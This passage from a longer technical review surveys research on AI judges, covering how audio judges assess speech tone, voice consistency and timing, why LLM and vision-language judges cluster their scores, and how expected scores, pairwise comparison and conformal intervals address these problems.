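A *transcript judge* is a language model that reads a written version of the speech, so it can't tell a sigh from a cheer. An *audio judge*, which many papers call a "large audio-language model", takes recordings as well as text and answers in text. It receives the sounds themselves, but it may still base its score mainly on the words.

Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both a transcript judge and an audio judge on pairs of spoken replies that people had already compared. On SpeakBench, where the instructions often call for a particular tone or accent, the transcript judge agreed with people 59.8 percent of the time and the audio judge 51.4 percent, with 33.3 percent expected by chance. On S2S-Arena, the transcript judge agreed 78.8 percent of the time and the audio judge 78.6 percent,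 with 50 percent expected by chance. A judge that reads only the transcript can therefore do well on a speech benchmark if people's overall choices depend mostly on the words.

Chandra and colleagues then collected separate human ratings of content, voice quality and *paralinguistics*, which covers tone, emotion and other features of delivery. Raters could prefer either reply or call both good or both bad, so chance was 25 percent. For paralinguistics, agreement with these ratings was:

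| Rater | SpeakBench | S2S-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Audio judge | 21.4% | 37.7% |
| Transcript judge | 29.8% | 35.4% |
| TRACE | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| Other human ratings | 82.0% | 75.0% |

TRACE, the researchers' own method, uses software to measure features such as pitch, energy and likely emotion, then gives the measurements and the transcript to a language model. Its lead suggests that the recordings contained useful information about tone that the audio judge failed to use.

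### Results in favour of audio judges

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in a study by Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*. In one task, four speech models read out 20 sentences with detailed instructions, such as to change pace partway through, stress a word or sob. In the other, each model played both parts in 20 short dialogues, with only the characters' background and a first line to go on. Four people per task and two audio judges rated the style of the results from 1 to 5. The average Pearson correlations were:

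| Raters compared | Style instructions | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.596 | 0.253 |
| A person and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.640 | 0.319 |
| A person and GPT-4o-audio | 0.355 | 0.305 |

Gemini agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. It had a small advantage because Chiang and colleagues combined five of its answers for each clip, which cancels some random variation. The role-play task is closer to judging fit, since the right tone depends on the situation, but people's ratings on it agreed only weakly. When judging whether a dialogue sounded like two real humans, Gemini was stricter than people towards two of the speech models and more lenient towards the other two. People said yes 25 percent of the time for Step-Audio and 43 percent for GPT-4o-mini-audio, while Gemini said yes 1 percent and 64 percent of the time.

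Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, tested more basic listening skills. GPT-4o-audio compared two clips at a time, first with a simple prompt and then with a prompt that joined the clips into one recording and added four solved examples. Two people answered the same questions. The percentages of correct answers, with 50 expected by chance, were:

| Question | Simple prompt | Better prompt | People |
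|---|---|---|---|
| Do the pronunciations match? | 46.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Which clip is faster? | 46.9 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Which English clip is more natural? | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Which Mandarin clip is clearer? | 70.5 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| Which Thai clip has better pronunciation? | 65.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 |

The judge came close to people on some measures of speech quality but not on pace or speaker identity, which matter for timing and for keeping the voice consistent. When comparing pace, it often chose a clip by its position. With the simple prompt, it picked the second clip in both presentation orders for 49.2 percent of pairs.

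Manakul and colleagues had much better results when they ranked whole systems. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge words, speech quality and tone separately, then took a majority vote. The resulting ranking of 13 speech systems on SpeakBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. On the same benchmark, Chandra and colleagues' audio judge, which used the same model, matched only 51.4 percent of individual human verdicts. Both results can hold because errors on single comparisons can cancel out over many of them, so a judge like this may be good enough to rank assistants but still be unreliable about any one reply.

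### A steady voice across turns

In *SpeakerSleuth*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether audio judges detect a change of voice. They made three versions of each of 606 dialogues in which one speaker has five turns. The first was unchanged, the second had one turn in a voice of the opposite gender, and the third had one turn in a similar voice. The words and rhythm stayed the same. Twelve judges received the speaker's five clips and a sample of the right voice, and decided whether the voice was consistent.

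The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 64.7 percent, which gives equal weight to changed and unchanged dialogues and would be 50 percent by chance. The researchers then added the other speakers' lines as text. Judges of fit need these lines to follow the conversation, but here they mostly did harm. The percentages of correct answers for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Unchanged, audio only | Unchanged, with text | Gender switch, audio only | Gender switch, with text |
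|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9 | 34.5 | 71.6 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4 | 91.9 | 45.5 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8 | 93.4 | 70.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 72.9 | 93.4 | 32.8 | 6.3 |

Nine of the twelve judges lost more than 20 percentage points on the gender switches. Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges rate a voice as consistent when the dialogue reads naturally, regardless of what the recordings contain.

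An unstable threshold may explain part of the effect. Removing the sample of the right voice, without adding text, also raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on unchanged dialogues to 92.6 percent and lowered its accuracy on gender switches to 13.9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse even on unchanged dialogues, which a bias towards answering "consistent" can't explain. Adding unrelated text of the same length would help show how much of the effect depends on the dialogue making sense.

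The stronger judges did better at choosing which of three versions of a missing turn was closest to the speaker's voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Software that compares numerical profiles of voices reached 99.2 percent, so a developer choosing between takes of the same line may not need an audio judge.

### The same words in a different tone

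Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether models use tone with *counterfactual audits*, which keep the transcript fixed and change only the delivery. The equivalent test for images is to alter one detail in a picture and see whether the score changes.

A user might say "My brother booked the restaurant without me" angrily or sadly, and each version calls for a different reply. In the standard test, the judge receives one recording and picks which of two replies suits it. In an easier test, it receives both recordings and matches each with its reply. The dataset contains 189 such pairs, made with synthetic speech.

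They also built a harder set from 500 conversations about tasks such as booking and navigation, with about ten turns each. The transcript is the same in both versions, but the user starts to sound frustrated at a different point, after a different failure by the assistant. The right reply addresses the failure that caused the frustration. With prompts that told the judges to attend to emotion, the percentages of correct answers were:

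| Judge | Single utterance, one recording | Single utterance, both recordings | Conversation, one recording | Conversation, both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |

Chance is 50 percent in every column. None of the eleven judges in the study scored above 54.5 percent on conversations with one recording, while five people who tried a sample scored between 88 and 92 percent. People's scores varied more on single utterances, from 62 to 100 percent.

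To find where the judges failed, Miller and colleagues asked each one to name the emotion in the recording and, separately, to choose the reply with the emotion stated in writing. For 19 percent of the single utterances, Gemini 3 Pro passed both checks but still chose the wrong reply when given the recording. GPT-4o more often failed by misidentifying the emotion. Better emotion recognition would help GPT-4o, but Gemini also has to use the emotion it recognizes when choosing a reply. Repeating the single-utterance test with human recordings gave very similar patterns of failure, so synthetic speech doesn't seem to be the cause.

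### Why comparing clips can be easier

Suppose a judge rates how angry a recording sounds from 0 to 1 and treats anything above 0.5 as angry. It gives the sad recording 0.30 and the angry one 0.45. If it hears them separately, it treats both as sad, picks the same reply twice and is right half the time. If it hears them together, it only has to tell which is angrier, and it matches both correctly. Judging whether a voice stays the same involves a similar threshold, for how much one person's voice can vary before it counts as someone else's, but choosing the closest of three clips doesn't require one.

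Two recordings also contain more evidence than one, but this accounts for only part of the difference. Suppose the judge's impressions of the two emotions follow normal distributions whose means are *d* standard deviations apart. An unbiased judge is then right with probability

one recording: Φ(*d*/2); both recordings: Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this model, Gemini 3 Pro's 65.3 percent with one recording implies about 71 percent with both. It actually scored 91.0 percent, so a badly placed threshold, or a preference for one reply whatever the recording, probably explains much of the gap.

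An ordinary pairwise comparison of replies wouldn't solve this problem, because the judge already had two replies in the standard test. A second recording of the user helped, but a real conversation has only one.

Comparison is also useless if the judge chooses by position. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had five open judges compare 600 pairs of music clips in both orders. Four picked the same position both times in 69 to 99 percent of pairs. One of these, Audio Flamingo 3, agreed with experts on 50 percent of pairs when it compared the clips directly, but on 66 percent when it scored them one at a time. The fifth and largest judge, Qwen3-Omni, was less affected by position and did slightly better with direct comparisons.

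### Timing and longer scenes

There is less evidence about timing. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-support conversations in which both sides could speak at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people rated 209 recordings on eight qualities. On how well the agent adapted its speaking rate, Gemini's ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.10 with a person's, compared with 0.17 between people. For audio quality during interruptions, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.25. The people agreed so little with each other that their ratings are a weak test of whether a judge recognises good timing.

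The judge also put some faults in different categories than people did. When the researchers distorted eight clips by cutting off the peaks of the sound wave, people lowered their ratings for audio clarity on all eight and for natural delivery on none. The judge lowered its ratings for natural delivery on four and for audio clarity on none. A developer who read the judge's scores might try to fix how the assistant speaks when the fault was in the audio quality.

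*DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on dramatic scenes and other spoken exchanges averaging about seven turns. The judge compared generated speech with the original recording, using a script that described the setting, characters and delivery. Its agreement with the most common human verdict ranged from 66 percent for following instructions to 82 percent for natural interaction, though the 82 percent comes from only 38 cases. These figures give half credit when only one side calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50 percent. The results are encouraging for judging speech in context, but the scripts state much of what a judge of an ordinary conversation would have to infer.

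### Music and sound effects

For sounds other than speech, *Cottage* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to rate how well a clip matches its caption and, separately, how good it sounds. Lin, Hsu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to explain its rating before giving it, then rewarded it for ranking clips in the same order as people did. On XACLE, a benchmark whose training data they had used, Cottage's ratings of the match had a Pearson correlation of 0.685 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.551 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.472 for CLAPScore (an audio counterpart of CLIPScore) and 0.162 for the Qwen model without their training. On Clotho, which they had not used for training, Cottage's lead over Gemini was smaller, at 0.607 to 0.548.

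One example suggests why the untrained model did so badly. The caption described a motor that speeds up, cuts out and slowly stops, but the clip was a steady drone. People rated the match 2.1 out of 5. Qwen rated it 4.5 and described a motor slowing to a stop, as if it had copied the caption. Cottage identified the constant hum and rated the match 1.8.

Judges of music can respond to the sound when rating whether a clip matches a prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced clips with ones that other models had generated for the same prompt, and all five judges' ratings of the match followed the clip they were given. Only two judges' ratings of musical quality clearly did the same.

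No published study appears to have tested judges on music or sound effects generated in response to a conversation. The judge prompt in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) can include an audio clip as well as a written request for music, and it has separate questions on instruction following and musical quality. A developer could adapt it for a follow-up such as "the same tune but slower" by supplying the earlier tune. *MixAssist* (2025) contains conversations about mixing music, but its judge rates written advice rather than music. DRAMA-Eval leaves out music, background ambience and sound effects. For the birthday greeting, a judge like Cottage might detect the barking behind the voice, but nobody has tested whether such a judge would connect it with the sister's fear of dogs.

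## Why scores pile up on a few numbers

*Score clustering* occurs when a judge's scores pile up on a few values, regardless of how much the images differ in quality. In an extreme case, BLIP-2 gave every generated image a zero when Ku and colleagues tested it. Milder clustering is harder to spot because many images may deserve the same score. If 80 of 100 birthday cards meet every requirement, a judge that gives those 80 a 5 is using the scale correctly.

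To tell whether the judge is clustering its scores or the cards really are similar in quality, a developer needs cards with known differences in quality. People could score the same hundred cards, or the developer could damage some good ones, painting out one lantern on some and all the lanterns on others. If people's scores run from 2 to 5 and the judge gives nearly every card a 4, the judge is clustering its scores.

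The main harm comes from ties, because tied scores don't show which card is better. If a judge gives 70 percent of cards a 4, 20 percent a 5 and 10 percent a 3, two cards picked at random will tie 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²).

Nearly all the research on score clustering is about models that judge text. VLMs write their scores in the same way, so the same causes probably apply when they judge generated images, but the effects could be larger or smaller.

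### How one number replaces several probabilities

Language models write in small units called tokens, and a score such as 4 is usually a single token. Before writing it, the judge assigns a probability to each possible score. We call these *score-token probabilities*. Judges are usually set to write the most probable score, and the developer sees only that number.

Here are the probabilities for two images on a scale from 1 to 5:

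| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |
| Image B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |

Both images get a 4, although the judge came close to giving A a 3 and B a 5. The *expected score* keeps this difference by weighting each score *s* by its probability *p*(*s*):

expected score = Σ *s* × *p*(*s*).

For image A, the expected score is 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.65. A filter with a threshold of 4 would keep both images if it used the written scores, but only image B if it used the expected scores.

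The expected score also loses some information. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and a judge that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both have an expected score of 4. An even split could mean that the request was ambiguous, as when the man asked to keep the lanterns but not the evening sky. A developer who wants to find such cases would also have to record the spread of the probabilities.

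Scores therefore cluster for two reasons. A judge that outputs only its most probable score can give two images the same number even when its probabilities for them differ, and those probabilities may themselves be skewed towards certain numbers. Using the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, fixes the first problem but not the second.

### Favourite digits and round numbers

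*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate summaries and dialogue replies. On some tasks, one digit dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. To address both problems, *G-EVAL* used expected scores, which are averages of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. On summaries, this raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, but GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514.

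For GPT-4, a second statistic fell instead, from 0.446 to 0.418. This was Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order each pair of outputs. Liu and colleagues explain that the whole-number scores contained many ties, which raised tau without making the judge better. A developer who relies on such a statistic could choose the judge whose scores cluster more.

A finer scale might seem to solve the problem. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate news summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the 64,000 scores fell between 70 and 100, with tall peaks at 90 and 95, and the models hardly used the range from 1 to 60. This preference for round numbers is *round-number bias*, which people also have. GPT-4's agreement with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau and averaged over four qualities of the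 summaries, was:

| Scale | One score | Average of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

For single scores, switching from a 5-point scale to a 10-point scale improved agreement, but switching to a 100-point scale lost half of that gain. Of all the methods tested, the 100-point scale gave the highest agreement on coherence and the lowest on fluency.

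A finer scale can even produce more ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score the two answers in each pair separately. On a 9-point scale, 17 percent of the pairs tied, and on a 99-point scale, 20 percent did. When they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each one, and rounded the result to a whole number, ties fell from 16 percent on the 9-point scale to 3 percent on the 99-point scale. The finer scale brought out differences between the answers, but only in those probabilities.

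*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with twelve graduate students on 150 text items. Agreement was best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. This doesn't necessarily contradict Stureborg and colleagues' results, because Li and colleagues measured scale agreement, not rank agreement, and let both people and judges use fractions. The best scale also varied between the study's six sets of items, so developers would do better to test a few scales on their own task than to copy one from another study.

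### Changing only the scale

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of how the scale affects scores. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and requests, then scored its own answers on thirteen scales. The answers, criteria and judge stayed the same, and the researchers converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. On average across the other twelve scales, 14.2 percent of scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0 to 5 scale.

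Some of the thirteen scales were deliberately strange, but common ones also gave different results. Between the 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 scales, about 9.6 percent of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100. Rounding can't explain this, since any value is within 10 points of a whole score on the 0 to 5 scale. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs. In a wider set of eight benchmarks, scores moved more often on tasks that called for judgement, such as writing (19.9 percent), than on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths (11.8 percent). Rating how well an image fits a conversation is more like the first group.

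On the 0 to 5 scale, 78.9 percent of the scores were 5. Good answers may explain part of this. On science and maths questions with known answers, GPT-5-mini scored right answers above wrong ones 91 percent of the time, counting ties as half. But GPT-5-mini was scoring its own answers, which may have raised the scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 out of 100, which leaves almost no room for a better assistant to score higher.

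Good answers can't explain what happened when Kim and colleagues moved the ends of the scale:

| Scale | Most common score | Share of scores | Value out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 |

The judge often wrote 7.0 whether the maximum was 7.0 or 7.2, though 7.0 converts to 100 points on the first scale and 80 on the second. On average, 81.5 percent of scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0 to 100 scale. An odd maximum doesn't always cause trouble, since the judge had no difficulty writing 2.04.

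The result on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, which no developer would choose, shows that a score depends partly on which numbers the judge tends to give. Unusual scales changed some judges' scores much more than others'. Between the 0 to 5 scale and one from 0.74 to 1.48, 5.3 percent of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7 percent of GPT-5.4's and 99.1 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's.

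Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score eight answering models on six scales. On both benchmarks, changing the scale didn't change the models' ranking, even where the average score fell by almost 10 points. It is therefore safer for a developer to compare two models on one scale than to compare this month's scores out of 10 with last month's scores out of 5.

### A judge that used two marks

Clustering can be severe even on an ordinary scale with detailed instructions. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had 26 LLM judges mark essays from a mock Thai bar exam out of 10, in half-mark steps. Three human examiners gave fifteen of the essays marks from 0 to 9, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of those fifteen either 3.5 or 7.5. Its legal explanations were coherent, so a developer who read only those would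 not have noticed the problem.

The marking rules may have contributed. The judge had to choose a category first and then a mark within its range, such as 7 to 8 for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. Across all 150 essays, Haiku gave only 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, which are all midpoints of categories, so it seems to have picked a category and written the middle value. The rules alone don't cause this, since Claude 4.6 Opus used six different marks on the same fifteen essays.

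### Earlier scores left in the prompt

Scores a judge has already seen can also shift its probabilities. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its coherence and consistency scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. The first score apparently acted as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. For the same reason, a judge that scores picture quality and then fit in one reply could give a well-drawn card a high fit score.

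The same thing can happen between turns. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that the text was a revision and had received a certain score before. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it revealed nothing about the text. For five of the judges, the note changed the results as follows:

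| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of scores of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 percentage points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing without the note, it gave a 5 a probability of 0.926 and a 4 a probability of 0.074. With the note, almost all the probability moved to 4, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Expected scores don't correct this kind of error. Here, the expected score would have fallen from 4.93 to 4.00.

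The note also contained an attempt number, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole shift. The experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise later ones, because every earlier score was low.

Instructions didn't remove the effect. On one summary, the note lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.46 with a warning to ignore earlier scores, and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse the text step by step. The warning did help in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories.

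The simplest solution is to leave earlier scores out, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend. In the card conversation, the judge needs the earlier messages and pictures to interpret "go back to the first version", but not the watercolour card's score of 2. A developer who scores all four turns in one continuous chat leaves that 2 in the prompt for the next two cards. Scoring each turn in a separate call avoids this, but each call then has to include the earlier messages and pictures again.

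### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies differ in cost and in whether they need score-token probabilities, which some model providers don't share:

| Remedy | Needs probabilities | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | Yes | One call per image |
| TrustJudge scoring | Yes | One call per image, on a 100-point scale |
| Repeated sampling | No | One call per sample |
| Described scale points | No | Writing and testing the descriptions |
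| Pairwise comparison | No | Two calls per pair, one in each order |

Expected scores have the best evidence relative to the compute they need. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judges on pairs of written answers with human preference labels. Expected values did better than the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without giving reasons, expected scores raised its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 percent. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.2 to 79.3 percent.

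The gain was smaller, from 85.1 to 87.4 percent, when GPT-4o had to write an explanation before scoring. Once a judge has written its reasons, it usually puts most of the probability on one score. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score distribution fell from about 10 percent of the scale's length to 4 percent. Asking for the score first would keep the wider spread but lose any benefit of the analysis.

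Expected scores can also recover values between round numbers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses them with a GPT-4o judge on a scale from 0 to 100. In its example, a judge assigns 60 percent probability to a score of 30 and 40 percent to a score of 40, which gives an expected score of 34.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) add two steps. They ask the judge for a score out of 100 and convert the expected score back to the original scale, and they rescale the probabilities of the allowed scores so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, any probability the judge gives to tokens that aren't scores lowers the expected score. For example, if the judge gives a 4 a probability of 90 percent and the other 10 percent goes to such tokens, the expected score is 3.6 instead of 4.

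TrustJudge measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own pairwise choices. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3 percent of pairs with written scores to 14.9 percent with its method. Most of that gain came from using probabilities, since G-EVAL's method on the 5-point scale already reached 15.8 percent. The measure favours any method that breaks ties. Two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one answer in a direct comparison, so even breaking ties at random would remove some conflicts.

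The evidence that TrustJudge makes scores more accurate is weaker. For Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, only 50 to 56 percent of its scores were closer to human-checked reference scores than the written scores were.

Developers without access to probabilities can estimate the expected score by running the judge several times, on a setting that chooses scores at random according to their probabilities, and averaging the results. Liu and colleagues did this 20 times per text because GPT-4 didn't provide probabilities at the time. For images A and B above, a single sampled score has a standard deviation of 0.57. With ten samples each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.26, which is usually enough to detect the true gap of 0.70. Detecting a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 260 samples per image.

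Sampling ten scores for each of ten thousand conversations takes 100,000 calls, and the benefit isn't certain. Stureborg and colleagues found that averaging ten scores helped on the 5-point scale but hurt on the 10-point scale.

Describing the points on the scale may help correct how the judge uses numbers. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give a perfect answer the maximum and a completely wrong one the minimum. With this instruction, fewer scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 scale. The share fell from 64.8 to 3.2 percent for maths problems, but only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent for Arena-Hard. Listing every allowed score helped less. Neither instruction fixes clustering itself. With the first, 95.4 percent of the maths scores were the maximum.

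Describing the middle scores might spread the results more. IMUG-Bench, for example, defines a 3 as noticeable inaccuracies. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) used a fixed rubric, then adjusted the scores to the human scale. In most tests, the centre and spread of the adjusted scores matched human ratings better than those of other methods. The adjustment alone could have produced much of that match, and it requires human ratings.

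Pairwise comparison avoids the scale. With two assistants, comparing 10,000 pairs of images in both orders takes 20,000 calls, the same as scoring each image once. With ten assistants, comparing every pair in both orders takes nine times as many calls as scoring. Pairwise comparison also can't show whether both images in a pair are bad.

Whether comparison is more accurate than separate scoring depends on the judge. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o did better when it chose between two answers than when it scored them separately (90.5 against 88.0 percent), while Llama-3.1-8B did worse (74.2 against 79.3 percent). Choices can also contradict one another, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang, Song and colleagues found such contradictions, or inconsistent ties, in 24.3 percent of GPT-4o's sets of five answers. Pairwise comparison works without probabilities,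 but adding them up from both orders of the answers before choosing a winner reduced this to 6.0 percent.

There is little evidence so far that pairwise comparison works for judging fit, since general-purpose judges mostly did little better than chance on InterMT's pairs. If a judge doesn't detect the puppy or connect it with the sister's fear of dogs, changing how it reports its verdict won't help.

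## Why a judge can rank well and still score badly

A judge can put every image in the right order and give every one of them the wrong score. In this invented example, people and two judges score five birthday cards out of 10:

| | Card A | Card B | Card C | Card D | Card E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Harsh judge | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Compressing judge | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.0 |

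Both judges rank the cards exactly as people do, so their Spearman correlations are 1. Their Pearson correlations are 1 and 0.99. But if the pass mark is 5, people pass three of the five cards, the harsh judge passes two, and the compressing judge passes all five.

Adding 2 points to each of the harsh judge's scores corrects them all. Adding the same number to every score can't correct the compressing judge, because it scores the poor cards too high and the good ones too low. *Lin's concordance correlation coefficient* accounts for both kinds of error by reducing the Pearson correlation when two sets of scores differ in average or spread. It is 0.79 for the harsh judge and 0.78 for the compressing one.

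### When the order is enough

A developer whose assistant draws four cards and sends the user the best one only needs the judge to rank them correctly, but a pass mark, a safety threshold or a published average depends on the scores themselves. A filter that blocks every card scoring below 5 would block none of these five if it used the compressing judge's scores.

If only the order of the images matters, the judge can compare them directly. In *GenArena* (2026), a small general-purpose VLM that compared edited images in pairs agreed with people's choices more often than EditScore-72B, a much larger specialised judge that scored images one at a time.

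People usually choose the better of two assistants by comparing their average scores, but a judge can get this comparison wrong even if it ranks the assistants correctly in every conversation. Suppose people prefer assistant A by 1 point in three conversations and assistant B by 1 point in a fourth, so A leads by half a point on average. If a judge gives the same margins in the first three but prefers B by 5 points in the fourth, B leads by half a point on average. Counting wins would avoid this, since A wins three to one either way.

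A judge can also pick the better option but misjudge how much better it is. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples, each showing code before and after a model had made it more readable. Both preferred the newer version in at least 18 pairs, but the judge's scores for the two versions were 2.8 times as far apart as the rater's. The size of the gap matters to a developer deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost.

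### Three judges of answers about images

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of agreement in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, using 5,717 written answers about images from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark. One person had scored each answer from 1 to 5. The judges were LLaVA-Critic-7B (an open VLM trained for judging), Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B (an open general-purpose VLM) and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

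| Judge | Pearson correlation | Same score as the person | Within 1 point | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 0.40 | 32.2% | 75.1% | 1.03 |
| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 34.2% | 76.1% | 1.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 32.1% | 70.3% | 1.12 |
| A judge that always gives 4 | None | 31.3% | 76.4% | 1.03 |

The last row follows from the distribution of the human scores. A judge that ignored the answers and always gave a 4 would match people's scores about as well as the real judges did, although it couldn't rank anything. The real judges' rankings had only modest correlations with people's, from 0.30 to 0.46, so the paper's title overstates their ability.

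The judges' average scores for each human score were:

| Human score | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

On average, two of the judges scored the worst answers near 3, and all three scored the best answers below 5. These errors largely cancel out over the whole set, so a developer who checked only the overall average would miss them. Phi-4's scores averaged only 0.08 points too high, and Gemini's 0.05 points too low.

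The judges' scores for poor answers averaged near 3, but they didn't usually give those answers a 3. LLaVA-Critic gave a 1 to 33 percent of the answers that people rated 1, a 3 to 17 percent, and a 4 or 5 to 37 percent. Gemini mostly used the ends of the scale. Mistakes can only raise the score of an answer that deserves a 1 and lower the score of one that deserves a 5, so averages can move towards the middle even if a judge seldom gives middle scores. For a safety threshold, the 37 percent that got a 4 or 5 is the more worrying figure.

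### Turning a score into an interval

Kumar and colleagues also measured how precisely the judges' outputs could predict a human score. They used *conformal prediction*, which gives a range of likely human scores for each item. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had already applied it to judges of text. For generated images, the simplest version would work like this:

1. Collect images that people have scored, and have the judge score them too.
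2. Use some of these images to fit a rule that predicts the human score from the judge's output.
3. Apply the rule to the remaining images, called the calibration set, and record how far each prediction is from the human score.
4. Sort these errors by size and find the one that about 90 percent of them don't exceed. With 99 calibration images, this is the 90th smallest.
5. For a new image, apply the rule, then add and subtract that error.

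If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 points and the rule predicts 3.2 for a new card, the interval runs from 1.8 to 4.6. The method works because the new card's error, when ranked with the 99 calibration errors, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

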